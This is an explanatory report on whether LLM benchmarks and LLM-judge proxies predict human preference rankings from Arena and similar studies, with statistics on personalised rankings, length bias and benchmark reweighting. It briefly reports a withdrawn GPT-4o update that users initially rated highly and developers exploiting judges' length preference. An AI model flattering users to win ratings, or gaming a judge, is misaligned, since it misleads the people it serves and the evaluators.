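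Even in programming, AI may have benefits other than saving time. One programmer in METR's second experiment compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Turning down $50 an hour to avoid working without AI is fairly strong evidence that it is worth something to the programmer, whether or not it makes the work faster.

The argument is weaker for advice, because people usually ask for advice to act on it. A person can enjoy hearing that a quarrel was the other side's fault and later regret losing the friend. Satisfaction also depends on when you measure it. The users who first tried the GPT-4o update seemed to like it, but OpenAI was withdrawing it three days after the full launch. For writing and companionship, a rating collected a week later would probably be a better target than one collected right after the answer.

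### Choosing what to predict

A developer therefore has to decide what a good result would be before looking for a task that predicts it. When people can check the result, as in choosing medical care or fixing a bug, the task should predict that result, and votes are just another proxy for it.

Measuring benefit is not always expensive. Bean and colleagues' participants earned about £2,900 in total, although collecting their responses took nearly eight weeks. The programmers in the first METR experiment worked for about 490 hours, which at $150 an hour comes to some $74,000. The harder problem is telling similar models apart. If people succeed at a rate p with either model, the number of responses needed per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d is roughly

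n = 15.7·p(1 − p) / d²

If p is 43%, as in the medical study, detecting a difference of five percentage points takes about 1,500 responses per model. Comparing ten models would take 15,000 responses and cost about £18,000 at the same rate of pay. No developer could repeat that for every unfinished version of a model, but one such trial could show which cheap tests rank the ten models in the same order as the trial results.

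When satisfaction is the target, the GPT-4o update is a reason to keep a separate check that high ratings can't override. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over problems in a model's behaviour even if A/B tests look good.

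## Whose judgement should a task predict?

A developer who wants to predict people's preferences still has to decide which people and which of their requests to consider. Arena's rating for a model averages over everyone who votes and everything they ask. That average is a good target for a task suite if people broadly agree. Otherwise, a developer could choose the wrong model for many users even with a suite that matches the average perfectly.

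### A ranking for each voter

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, looked for disagreement in a public set of Arena votes from 2023. They took the 115 of its 13,383 users who had voted at least 25 times and fitted a separate ranking of 20 models for each. They then calculated the rank correlation between each person's ranking and the overall one, leaving out models the person had never voted on.

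They did this with Bradley–Terry ratings and again with Elo, a rating method from chess. Elo starts every model at 1,000 points and goes through the votes in order. After each vote, the winner gains, and the loser loses,

32 × (1 − the winner's expected chance of winning)

points. A win between equals is worth 16 points, and a win by a strong favourite is worth very little.

| | Bradley–Terry | Elo |
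|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation with the overall ranking | 0.043 | 0.432 |
| 95% interval for the mean | −0.009 to 0.095 | 0.387 to 0.478 |
| Range across users | −0.547 to 0.747 | −0.317 to 0.903 |
| Users with a significant correlation | 9.6% | 42.6% |

Taken at face value, the Bradley–Terry column means the overall ranking barely predicts a typical user's preferences. Gârbacea and colleagues favour this reading. They suggest that Bradley–Terry captures individual tastes, while Elo smooths them towards the aggregate, so real disagreement may be even greater than the Elo figure implies.

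But each personal Elo ranking used only that person's votes and gave every model the same starting rating, so any smoothing would have pulled the ratings towards equality, not towards the overall ranking. The correlation of 0.43 almost certainly came from the votes. Since both methods used the same votes, the Bradley–Terry figure of 0.04 probably reflects the fitting more than people's tastes.

### Six battles per model

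The personal rankings rest on very little data. The 115 users averaged 59 queries each, but 20 models form 190 pairs, so an average user saw less than a third of the pairs and saw each model in about six battles.

Bradley–Terry can rank models poorly with so few votes. Suppose one model won both of its battles and another won nine out of ten, all against average opponents. Bradley–Terry chooses the ratings that make the results most probable. For the unbeaten model that rating is infinitely high, so it ranks first. Under Elo, the unbeaten model gains about 31 points and the other gains about 100, so the other ranks first, which seems more sensible. With thousands of votes per model, this problem disappears and Elo's weakness matters more. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* notes that Elo ratings depend heavily on the order of the battles.

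Ties may also contribute. The study's Elo formula counts a tie as half a win for each model, while its Bradley–Terry formula allows only wins and losses. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that Bradley–Terry rankings did poorly when many comparisons ended in ties. But it isn't obvious that either problem explains a correlation as low as 0.04.

The Elo figure isn't a clean measure of disagreement either, because personal rankings would differ by chance even if everyone had the same preferences. After n battles against similar opponents, a rating has a standard error of roughly 347/√n points. If the models' true ratings have a standard deviation of s and the standard error is e, a personal ranking should have a correlation with the true one of about

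s / √(s² + e²)

The table applies this to users with the minimum, average and maximum number of queries, treating each query as one vote.

| Votes | Standard error | Expected correlation, s = 100 | Expected correlation, s = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 220 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| 59 | 143 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 380 | 56 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

RSI Arena had a spread of about 100 points in its first round. With that spread, 0.43 is only a little below what we would expect if nobody disagreed, since most of the 115 users probably had fewer than 59 votes. A spread of 150 leaves more room for real disagreement. The narrow intervals in the study don't settle how much users really disagree, because they describe the average correlation and not the accuracy of each person's ranking. A better test would split each person's votes in two and fit a ranking to each half. If the two rankings matched each other better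 than they matched the overall ranking, the person would have a stable taste of their own.

Much of the noise comes from people changing their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and chose the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. This rate is what we would expect if each judgement had a 20% chance of going against the person's settled preference, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with identical tastes would then also disagree about a third of the time.

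Gârbacea and colleagues offer some evidence of stable differences. They trained a program to predict a person's ratings from the topics and style of their queries. Its error was 35% lower for Elo ratings and 12% lower for Bradley–Terry ratings than if it had always predicted the average. However, they tested it on only 18 people and chose its settings to do well on those same 18, which probably exaggerates the improvement.

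### Age, politics and region

Votes from many similar people can reduce the noise, but Arena's operators don't know who its visitors are. Researchers have this information about participants they recruit. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected 8,011 conversations at the end of 2023 from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Most participants had six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a slider.

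Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, a 7-billion-parameter Llama fell seven in Asia, and PaLM 2 fell four in the US. Rankings also varied with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

Some of these regional shifts may be due to chance. Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people hardly separated the top ten models. The UK and US had quotas of at least 300 people each, which left at most 900 for the rest of the world.

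The findings on who chooses the model are more useful to a developer. In the US sample, the most popular model, shown alongside three random rivals, would be a person's first choice only 45% of the time. The whole population tended to be less satisfied with a model picked by 100 men than with one picked by a representative sample of 100 people. A model picked by 100 white participants gave good average satisfaction across the population but made non-white participants worse off.

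*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes a much larger study, HUMAINE, run at Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. The researchers paid 23,404 people in the UK and US to compare 28 models. Each participant picked a topic, sent the same messages to two models at once, and judged them after at least three turns. The researchers divided participants into 22 groups by country, age, ethnicity and politics, with 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons per group.

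Age made the most difference. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

These shifts are modest. Two unrelated rankings of 28 models would differ by 9.3 places on average, and an average shift of 2.8 places corresponds to a rank correlation of roughly 0.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and in the older groups in both countries. A developer who picked it based on the average would have served most of these groups well. Many lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so part of the shift is probably noise.

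It is also unclear whether older people have different tastes or just ask different things, because participants chose their own topics. Kirk and colleagues found that people still disagreed when they had asked nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, but most everyday requests are less divisive.

### The ranking changes with the request

In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) predicted a separate ranking of models for every prompt. They took a small chat model and replaced the layer that chooses the next word with one that rates each of 130 models for the given prompt. The usual Bradley–Terry formula then converts these ratings into predicted votes. They trained the program on up to 1.5 million Arena votes, adjusting it to make those votes as probable as possible. The program isn't given the models' answers, but it learns from past votes that, for example,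 OpenAI's o1-mini tends to beat GPT-4o on arithmetic and lose to it on suspenseful horror stories.

On 41,507 votes held back from training, the ordinary ranking predicted the results somewhat better than a coin flip. The prompt-specific rankings improved on the ordinary ranking by several times that margin. So the prompt contains a lot of information about which model will win that a single rating leaves out.

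Frick and colleagues then built a router, which sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted rating, and entered it in Arena as a single model. The best version scored 1,389, and the best single model available to it scored 1,364. A 25-point lead means winning about 54% of votes, so choosing a model for each prompt helped, but only modestly. The router's lowest category score was 51 points above the single model's lowest.

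A later analysis used simpler methods and also found large differences between uses. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 Arena votes from 2025 into 53 categories and ranked the models in each:

| Category | Correlation with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering, home maintenance, servers and storage | over 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
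| Web page design and programming | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses. About 30% of all prompts were about programming and AI, so the overall ranking gives those uses far more weight than someone choosing a model for a cooking site would want.

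The average also includes votes that may mean very little. More than 1,000 prompts were bare greetings such as "hi there", and visitors picked a winner in 79% of those battles, compared with 72.5% across all prompts.

### When every order is wrong

Averaging can fail even with unlimited votes from people who never change their minds. Suppose three equally large groups rank three models as follows:

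| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C by the same margin. Groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A. Each model beats one rival and loses to the other, although every voter has a consistent ranking.

Any score puts the three models in some order, and every order gets at least one pair wrong. The order A, B, C, for example, gets the first two pairs right but puts A above C, when most people prefer C. Pairwise ranking accuracy therefore can't exceed two thirds, however good the task suite is. Bradley–Terry gives the three models equal ratings and predicts 50% for every pair, when the true figure is 67%.

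*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) reports such a cycle in Arena's votes on questions about images. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Narrow margins can produce a cycle by chance. Every dataset in the paper still had one model that beat all the others, so cycles may make the middle of a ranking meaningless without casting doubt on the winner.

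Cycles become more likely as the number of models grows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that if people rank n models at random, the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)^(n/3) when n is a multiple of three. For 30 models, the bound is about 44%. Real voters agree far more than random ones do, so this is not an estimate for Arena.

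A ranking can also leave out a large group even when there is no cycle. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of people rank six models from a to f and the other 40% rank them from f to a. Bradley–Terry ranks the models in the majority's order, so anyone who tries only the top three gets a, b and c, the three the minority likes least. The paper also describes a second population in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c but the results for every pair are the same, so pairwise totals can't show which population voted.

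Their remedy is still a single ranking, but with a rule for representing minorities. If more than 1/k of users prefer a model to everything in the top k, that model should be in the top k too. In the example, 40% is more than a third, so f belongs in the top three. The method needs several votes from each person, and more as k grows, while an Arena visitor may vote only once. Haghtalab and colleagues also prove only a weaker guarantee, with a limit of about 16/k instead of 1/k, which excludes nothing when the list is short. The method did much better than that guarantee in experiments based on Arena data.

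### One ranking or many

Splitting votes equally among g rankings multiplies each rating's standard error by √g. Even in a single ranking, about 140,000 Arena votes were too few to determine the order of the models in second to eighth place (*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, 2026).

| Ranking | Data needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One average | about 1,000 votes per model or more | hides disagreement between people and between uses |
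| By group | thousands of comparisons per group, with personal details | hides disagreement within each group |
| By use | thousands of votes per use, or a program that predicts them | treats everyone who makes the same request alike |
| By person | about 1,000 votes from each person, for 20 models | nobody else can easily check it |

A company can afford to rank models separately for each group of people. HUMAINE's participants earned roughly £54,000 in total, at £9 an hour and about 15 minutes per comparison. Choosing the groups is harder, because people differ in many ways besides age, ethnicity and politics.

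A separate ranking for each person isn't feasible using only that person's votes. Even a thousand votes would leave a standard error of about 35 points, and the most active of the 115 Arena users had sent 380 queries. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proposes a method that needs fewer votes from each person. A reward model first learns from many people which general features of answers matter, and a new user's votes are then needed only to set the weight of each feature.

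Personal rankings are also hard for anyone else to verify. In a small test reported in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), human judges agreed with each other on 94% of comparisons for ordinary prompts but only 40% for prompts tailored to a particular user.

For most developers, a ranking by use is probably the best compromise. They can see what their users ask from their own logs, and the differences between uses in Arena's data look larger than those between HUMAINE's groups. Collecting votes for a narrow use can be slow. SQL database queries made up only 0.6% of Arena's prompts, so Frick and colleagues estimated that a stable SQL ranking would require about a million votes across all prompts. Given 100 to 250 prompts from a category and no new votes, their program came close to the best achievable ranking for that category, although it can't rank models missing from its training data. Jung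 and colleagues built a tool that lets developers choose and weight categories of Arena prompts and see how the ranking changes.

Either method still relies on Arena visitors' opinions of the answers. Their opinions may be enough for questions about recipes, but a hospital choosing a model for its doctors would want to know what doctors think. *MedArena* (2026) collected votes from clinicians and built a separate ranking from them.

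## Which kinds of task follow human rankings most closely?

The best-known proxies copy Arena's procedure but replace the voters with an LLM judge. Others avoid judging open-ended answers by checking answers by rule, reusing questions from older benchmarks, or asking models to pick the better of two answers instead of writing one. Test developers usually report how well their scores match Arena's ranking, but each team used different models at a different time. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) compares most of the designs on the same 23 models.

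### AlpacaEval and its length correction

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into a public demo of Alpaca, an early chat model. The tested model and a fixed comparison model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, reads the two answers in random order and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the tested model's win rate.

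The designers knew that the judge preferred long answers, but they left this alone because people had tended to prefer them too. Then developers started competing on the leaderboard. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when they added a sentence telling it to be concise, and 64.3% when the added sentence asked for as much detail as possible.

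Like style control on Arena, their correction estimates the result for answers of equal length. It starts with a logistic regression on the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q + φ·tanh(d/s) + h))

Here q is the difference in quality between the two models, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference in length. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts, and h accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The function tanh levels off at 1, so an extremely long answer gains little over a very long one. After fitting the coefficients, the program sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities.

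Suppose two models are equally good (q = 0), the instruction is average (h = 0) and φ is 0.6. If one model's answer is a standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46, and the judge picks the longer answer 61% of the time, which the length correction reduces to 50%.

With the correction, the same two added sentences moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, rose 20 places on the leaderboard. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Arena increased from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

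### Arena-Hard and WildBench

Many of AlpacaEval's instructions are easy, and two good models will both answer an easy question well. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, looked for real requests that would show up differences between models. They built Arena-Hard in four steps:

1. They took 200,000 prompts from Arena, removed duplicates, longer conversations and prompts in other languages than English, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics.
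2. GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt a point for each of seven qualities: being specific, needing specialist knowledge, being complex, requiring problem-solving, requiring creativity, demanding technical accuracy, and having a real-world use.
3. They discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics with an average below five.
4. They drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

A friendly greeting earned none of the seven possible points, while a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video earned all seven. To test this scoring, the team had a judge compare stronger and weaker models on prompts with different point totals. The stronger model's lead tended to grow as the prompts' totals rose.

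The scoring resembles AlpacaEval's. A judge writes its own solution to the prompt, then compares the model's answer with that of a fixed comparison model (originally GPT-4 from March 2023) on a five-point scale. It compares each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model for about $20.

Li and colleagues also measured separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% intervals don't overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the pairs among 20 models. MT-Bench, an older benchmark with an LLM judge, separated only 22.6%, although its rank correlation with Arena was still 0.90. A benchmark can therefore rank models in nearly the right order without giving a developer much confidence about any particular pair.

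Arena-Hard's scores had a correlation of 0.932 with Arena's English ranking of April 2024. The often-quoted figure of 98.6% comes from a more closely matched comparison, with style control applied to both and the Arena ranking based only on hard English prompts.

*WildBench* (2024) also uses requests from real users, and people reviewed every task in the final set. Its designers wanted harder and more varied tasks than AlpacaEval's, which include about 20 requests for recipes. Many of the tasks set several conditions at once, and for each task the judge is given a checklist of what a good answer should contain. The mix is broader than Arena-Hard's, which leans towards technical problems. According to Liu and colleagues, 14% of WildBench is creative writing, 17% is looking for information and 12% is reasoning. Of the benchmarks, WildBench came closest to the human ratings in both rounds of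 RSI Arena.

### Three designs without a judge of new answers

MixEval matches each question from real users with a similar item in existing benchmarks. For example, a question about why leaves turn red might be matched with a school science question about chlorophyll. The model answers the benchmark item, which already has an answer key. Some items are multiple choice, and others need an answer of a few words, which an LLM compares with the key. This is much easier than judging an essay and costs about 10 cents per model.

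IFEval tests whether a model does exactly what it is told, regardless of what users usually ask. Its 541 prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as to use no commas or to write at least 300 words. Strict grading checks the answer as it stands, while loose grading allows some slips, such as an introductory line before the requested text. The program doesn't check whether the answer is true, interesting or even sensible.

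Liu and colleagues designed AlignEval to score models on how well they judge answers, not on the answers they write. They assumed that models better at recognising good answers are also better at writing them. They first tested this assumption on 15 models with the Arena-Hard prompts. GPT-4o judged the models' answers, and the team then measured how often each model, acting as a judge, agreed with GPT-4o's choices. The models' ranking as writers and their ranking as judges had a correlation of 0.97.

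That figure excludes about half of the pairs, because GPT-4o changed its choice on them when the two answers swapped places. With those pairs included, the correlation was 0.79.

The finished benchmark has 2,671 pairs of answers. A new model picks the better answer in each pair, and its score is its agreement with labels that GPT-4o had already provided. A second version uses labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both versions ranked a model related to the labeler higher than human voters did. GPT-4o's labels put an earlier GPT-4o second of the 23 models, and Claude's labels put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, while the human votes put them third and fourth.

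### The correlations measured again

Liu and colleagues compared the designs using Arena's ranking from 18 April 2025. Their 23 models ranged from Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was then tenth on Arena. They calculated each correlation twice, against the rankings with and without style control. They didn't include WildBench.

| Benchmark | ρ at release | ρ in 2025, style control | ρ in 2025, no style control |
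|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, loose grading | – | 0.919 | 0.893 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.932 | 0.905 | 0.936 |
| AlignEval, Claude's labels | – | 0.885 | 0.848 |
| Arena-Hard with style control | 0.986 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| AlignEval, GPT-4o's labels | – | 0.856 | 0.847 |
| MixEval, hard version | – | 0.816 | 0.727 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.94 | 0.761 | 0.839 |
| AlpacaEval with length correction | 0.98 | 0.746 | 0.815 |

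Liu and colleagues conclude that all the alignment benchmarks (their term for tests meant to match people's preferences) followed human rankings less closely than reported at release, with AlpacaEval and MixEval falling most. They think this is because the newer, stronger models are harder to tell apart. For Arena-Hard, however, the conclusion depends on which ranking is used. Its release figure of 0.932 was for a ranking without style control, and a year later it scored 0.936 against the same kind of ranking. AlpacaEval fell by at least 0.10 against either kind of ranking.

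Competition for places on the leaderboard may explain part of the fall in AlpacaEval's correlation with human rankings. When Dubois and colleagues introduced the length correction, open models trained on preferences lost the most, which fits the idea that their developers had already learned to exploit the judge. But in 2025 the correction slightly lowered the correlation with both rankings.

The most surprising result is IFEval's first place. Its correlation of 0.919 has a rough 95% interval of 0.79 to 0.97, so its lead over Arena-Hard could be due to chance. But IFEval costs nothing to grade and was designed mainly to check whether models follow formatting and similar instructions, and it still did about as well as Arena-Hard, which requires paying for a strong model to compare whole answers.

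Combining the two kinds of test also predicts human rankings well. Averaging a model's ranks on IFEval and Arena-Hard gave a correlation of 0.946, and pairing IFEval with either version of AlignEval gave the same figure. Adding IFEval to the length-corrected AlpacaEval raised its correlation from 0.746 to 0.925. The best combination was IFEval with a simplified version of Arena-Hard in which GPT-4o only named the better answer, which reached 0.958. This version of Arena-Hard cost $2 per model instead of $20, and on its own it did as well as the original (0.911).

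### What happens among similar models

Correlations around 0.9 come from comparisons that include very weak models, so they don't show that a benchmark can help choose between strong ones. For the 11 models that people rated highest, the scores published by Liu and colleagues give a correlation of only about 0.5 for Arena-Hard, and between 0.35 and 0.4 for IFEval, MixEval and the length-corrected AlpacaEval. None of these correlations passes the usual significance threshold, which is about 0.6 for 11 models.

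This is another case of range restriction, which Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured more carefully in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*. They had 12 LLM judges rank 18 models, then recalculated the agreement with Arena using only pairs of models with similar ratings. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. They excluded pairs whose human ratings had overlapping intervals, so uncertainty about which model people preferred can't explain the results.

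Agreement fell sharply for almost every judge when the models had similar ratings. With GPT-4o judging answers to AlpacaEval's instructions, τ dropped by 0.25 for pairs about 40 rating points apart or closer, so roughly one more pair in eight was ranked in the wrong order. A 40-point lead corresponds to winning 56% of votes. Developers often have to choose between versions of a model that are at least that close.

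### Choosing a comparison model

Part of the trouble with similar models comes from comparing each model with a single baseline instead of with every other model. For 22 models, this reduces the number of comparisons per prompt from 231 to 21. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both do this, and Gao and colleagues found that it did little harm for most strong judges when the baseline was GPT-4 from March 2023.

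Other comparison models reduce agreement with the human ranking more. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* tested each of 22 models as the comparison model on a newer, 750-prompt version of Arena-Hard, with five judges. Depending on the judge, the best and worst choices differed by 0.18 to 0.31 in τ with the human ranking, or 9 to 15 percentage points in pairwise ranking accuracy. The choice of comparison model mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

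With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, was the worst one to compare others against. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. If models A and B both lose to o3 on a prompt, that prompt doesn't show which is better. A very weak comparison model causes the same problem because nearly every model beats it. Models from the middle of the ranking worked best.

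Even with a well-chosen comparison model, many prompts don't help tell two models apart because both get the same verdict. The verdicts differed on at most 61% of prompts, and on 45% when the comparison model was o3. If one model is slightly better and wins 55% of the prompts where the verdicts differ, detecting this reliably takes 617 such prompts. The benchmark's 750 prompts are therefore too few, and it would need between 1,012 and 1,372 in total.

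Money is better spent on adding prompts than on adding comparisons per prompt. Gao and colleagues fixed the total number of verdicts and found that the judge agreed with people most when it saw many different prompts with few comparisons on each.

But a better comparison model can't solve the whole problem. When the judges compared every pair of the 22 models directly, without a comparison model, τ with the human ranking was between 0.33 and 0.51. At 0.51, even the best judge put about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order.

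### Do judges and people simply share a taste for length?

Arena's visitors and many LLM judges favor long answers, so a judge could reproduce the human ranking by picking the longer answer, even if it can't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Style clearly affects Arena-Hard scores to some extent. When Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to explain things in as much detail as possible, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the same instruction lowered its score slightly, from 41.7 to 39.8.

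Answer length explains little of the difference between models' Arena-Hard scores. The same team calculated how models would have scored if the judge had always picked the longer answer, and the rank correlation between those scores and the real ones was only 0.17. In the published results, Llama 3.1 8B wrote some of the longest answers, averaging 861 tokens, but won only 21% of comparisons, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 567 tokens and came first with 79%.

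IFEval matched the human ranking as well as any judge did, although its program gives no credit for unrequested length, headings or bold text. So a proxy can predict which models people prefer without rewarding the long answers they like.

The two 2025 columns in the table can help check whether shared taste explains much of the match. If it does, adjusting the human ranking for style should weaken the match for benchmarks with judges and strengthen it for those that ignore style. The results roughly fit this prediction. AlpacaEval lost 0.08 and Arena-Hard 0.03, while IFEval with loose grading gained 0.03 and MixEval 0.09. But the length-corrected AlpacaEval, which should have gained, lost 0.07, and IFEval with strict grading also lost a little. With 23 models, shifts of this size could be chance.

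A shared preference for style therefore probably explains some of the match between judges and people, but not most of it. The 23 models differ greatly in general ability, which could account for much of IFEval's match with human rankings, so its result doesn't establish that people care most about precise obedience. MixEval, which tests a broad range of knowledge, matched human rankings less closely than IFEval did. This suggests that following instructions adds something beyond general ability, but the difference is too small to be sure.

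### Tasks that adapt to the models

All the designs so far use a fixed set of items, which is a particular problem for research agents (systems that search the web and write reports) because the right answers change as the web does. In *DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the examiner is a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, that writes new questions for each contest. It picks a topic from Google Trends, collects linked web pages about it and writes a question that can be answered from them. A typical question requires the agent to identify something from indirect clues, then gather several facts about it and its competitors. The examiner also writes a checklist from the same pages.

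Two agents answer, and the examiner compares their reports with the checklist before considering layout and general helpfulness. If both do well, the next question is harder. If one agent loses narrowly, the next question requires more reasoning steps if that agent misidentified the subject, or more facts if it missed some. The contest stops when one agent is clearly better or has a large enough lead, or when the examiner reaches a limit on rounds.

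The ranking of six agents had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by votes on Arena's search leaderboard, and the two differed only in the order of fifth and sixth place. A random order would do this well only one time in 120. But the human ranking is itself uncertain, because five of the six agents were within 17 rating points of each other, and a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of votes.

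The same weakness affects the comparison with other benchmarks for research agents. Their correlations with the votes ranged from 0.76 to −0.90, but each covered only four to six agents. With so few agents, most of them nearly tied, even a correlation of −0.90 is weak evidence that a benchmark measures the opposite of what people want.

The DR-Arena paper explains the one swap by suggesting that the examiner penalised Claude Opus 4.1 for made-up figures that voters overlooked because the reports were well written. If so, the examiner was probably the better judge of the reports, and matching the votes perfectly would have made DR-Arena a worse test of research.

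### What the good proxies have in common

The tests that follow human rankings most closely tend to use real requests, score whole answers, reward models for following instructions, and be hard enough to separate the models. Each feature has exceptions, which help explain why it works.

WildBench and Arena-Hard both use real requests, but Li and colleagues found that scores on real requests followed Arena's ranking more closely when the requests were filtered than when they were chosen at random. They tested two random samples of 500 Arena prompts, which should represent what voters ask better than Arena-Hard's filtered set does. The random samples had correlations of 0.65 and 0.73 with Arena's ranking, compared with 0.95 for Arena-Hard under the same conditions. Requests from WildChat, another collection of real conversations, gave 0.46 when chosen at random and 0.92 after filtering.

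Random noise can't be the main reason, because the random Arena samples separated about 75% of model pairs, not far below the filtered set's 80.5%. The judge seems to have ranked models differently than people did on ordinary requests. Perhaps people choose between two adequate answers to a simple question by tastes the judge doesn't share, while on a hard question people and the judge both pick the answer that works. IFEval is an exception in the other direction, since researchers wrote its instructions so that a program could check them.

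Scoring whole answers matters because people read whole answers when they judge models. MixEval takes its topics from real questions but scores only a choice or a few words, and it matched human rankings less closely than Arena-Hard did, so covering the right subjects is evidently not enough. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) found in *BenchBrowser* that models at the top of a multiple-choice test about Hinduism could drop almost to the bottom when items on the same subject asked them to complete a text instead.

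In AlignEval, a model only chooses between two answers and writes none itself, yet the match with Arena still reached 0.885. The model has to read and weigh whole answers, so the ability tested may be close to the one that matters. The source of the labels mattered less than one might expect. When Liu and colleagues tested the models as judges on 4,188 pairs labelled by people, the match with Arena was 0.813, lower than with labels from GPT-4o or Claude. They suspect that the requests in that set were less carefully chosen.

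The case for instruction following depends heavily on IFEval, which also provides counterexamples. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest score of the 23 models, but people ranked it level with GPT-4o mini in sixth place, behind four models with lower IFEval scores and one whose score was almost as high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was ninth on IFEval but fourth with voters. The top 11 models all scored between 83 and 93, and once models can follow nearly every instruction, the few they miss are weak evidence of which model is better.

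Difficulty has the best experimental support, because Gao and colleagues changed the prompts while keeping the judge the same. When GPT-4o chose between answers, replacing AlpacaEval's instructions with Arena-Hard's raised its correlation with human rankings from 0.88 to 0.94. For Mixtral, a much weaker judge, the correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.74. They report that Arena-Hard's prompts always did better, but their results include exceptions. When Llama 3.1 70B scored each answer separately and the team converted the scores into wins and losses, the harder prompts lowered its correlation from 0.88 to 0.72. A judge that can't solve a problem may not be able to grade the solutions one at a time.

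A test can also be too hard, as one set of competition mathematics problems was for most of the models in RSI Arena. The best difficulty is one where the models being compared succeed on different items. That level changes as models improve, so prompts that separated the models of 2024 may not separate this year's.

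## Can existing tasks be reweighted to match human preferences?

Existing benchmarks contain tens of thousands of items with answer keys. If only some of these items track what people like, a developer could keep the items and change how much each one counts. Gutierrez and colleagues call this benchmark alignment. The goal is to find item weights that reproduce a target ranking of some models, such as one based on human votes, and that also rank new models correctly.

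### Learning the weights

Their method, BenchAlign, ranks models by the weighted sum of their item scores, S(i) for model i. It takes every pair of training models in which the target ranking puts model i above model j, and adds up

loss = Σ log(1 + e^−(S(i) − S(j)))

where log is the natural logarithm. A pair adds almost nothing to the loss if the preferred model is far ahead, and a lot if it is far behind. The best weights are those with the smallest total.

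Suppose model A passes only item 1, model B passes only item 2, and people prefer B. If both items have a weight of 1, the models tie and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. With weights of 0.2 and 1.8, B leads by 1.6 and the loss falls to log(1 + e^−1.6), or 0.184.

The program finds such weights in small steps. For each pair, it moves the weight of item m in proportion to

(1 − P) · (x(i, m) − x(j, m)), with P = 1 / (1 + e^−(S(i) − S(j)))

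Here x(i, m) is model i's score on item m, and P is the Bradley–Terry probability that i beats j, on a different scale. In the example, P starts at 0.5, so item 2 gains weight and item 1 loses the same amount. When B leads by 1.6, P is 0.83 and each update is a third as large as the first. If both models pass an item, or both fail it, that pair doesn't change the item's weight.

One pair of models can't show why people preferred B. They may have liked the skill item 2 tests, or B may have had a better tone. Separating these explanations requires many models with different mixtures of strengths, which is why the method needs so much data.

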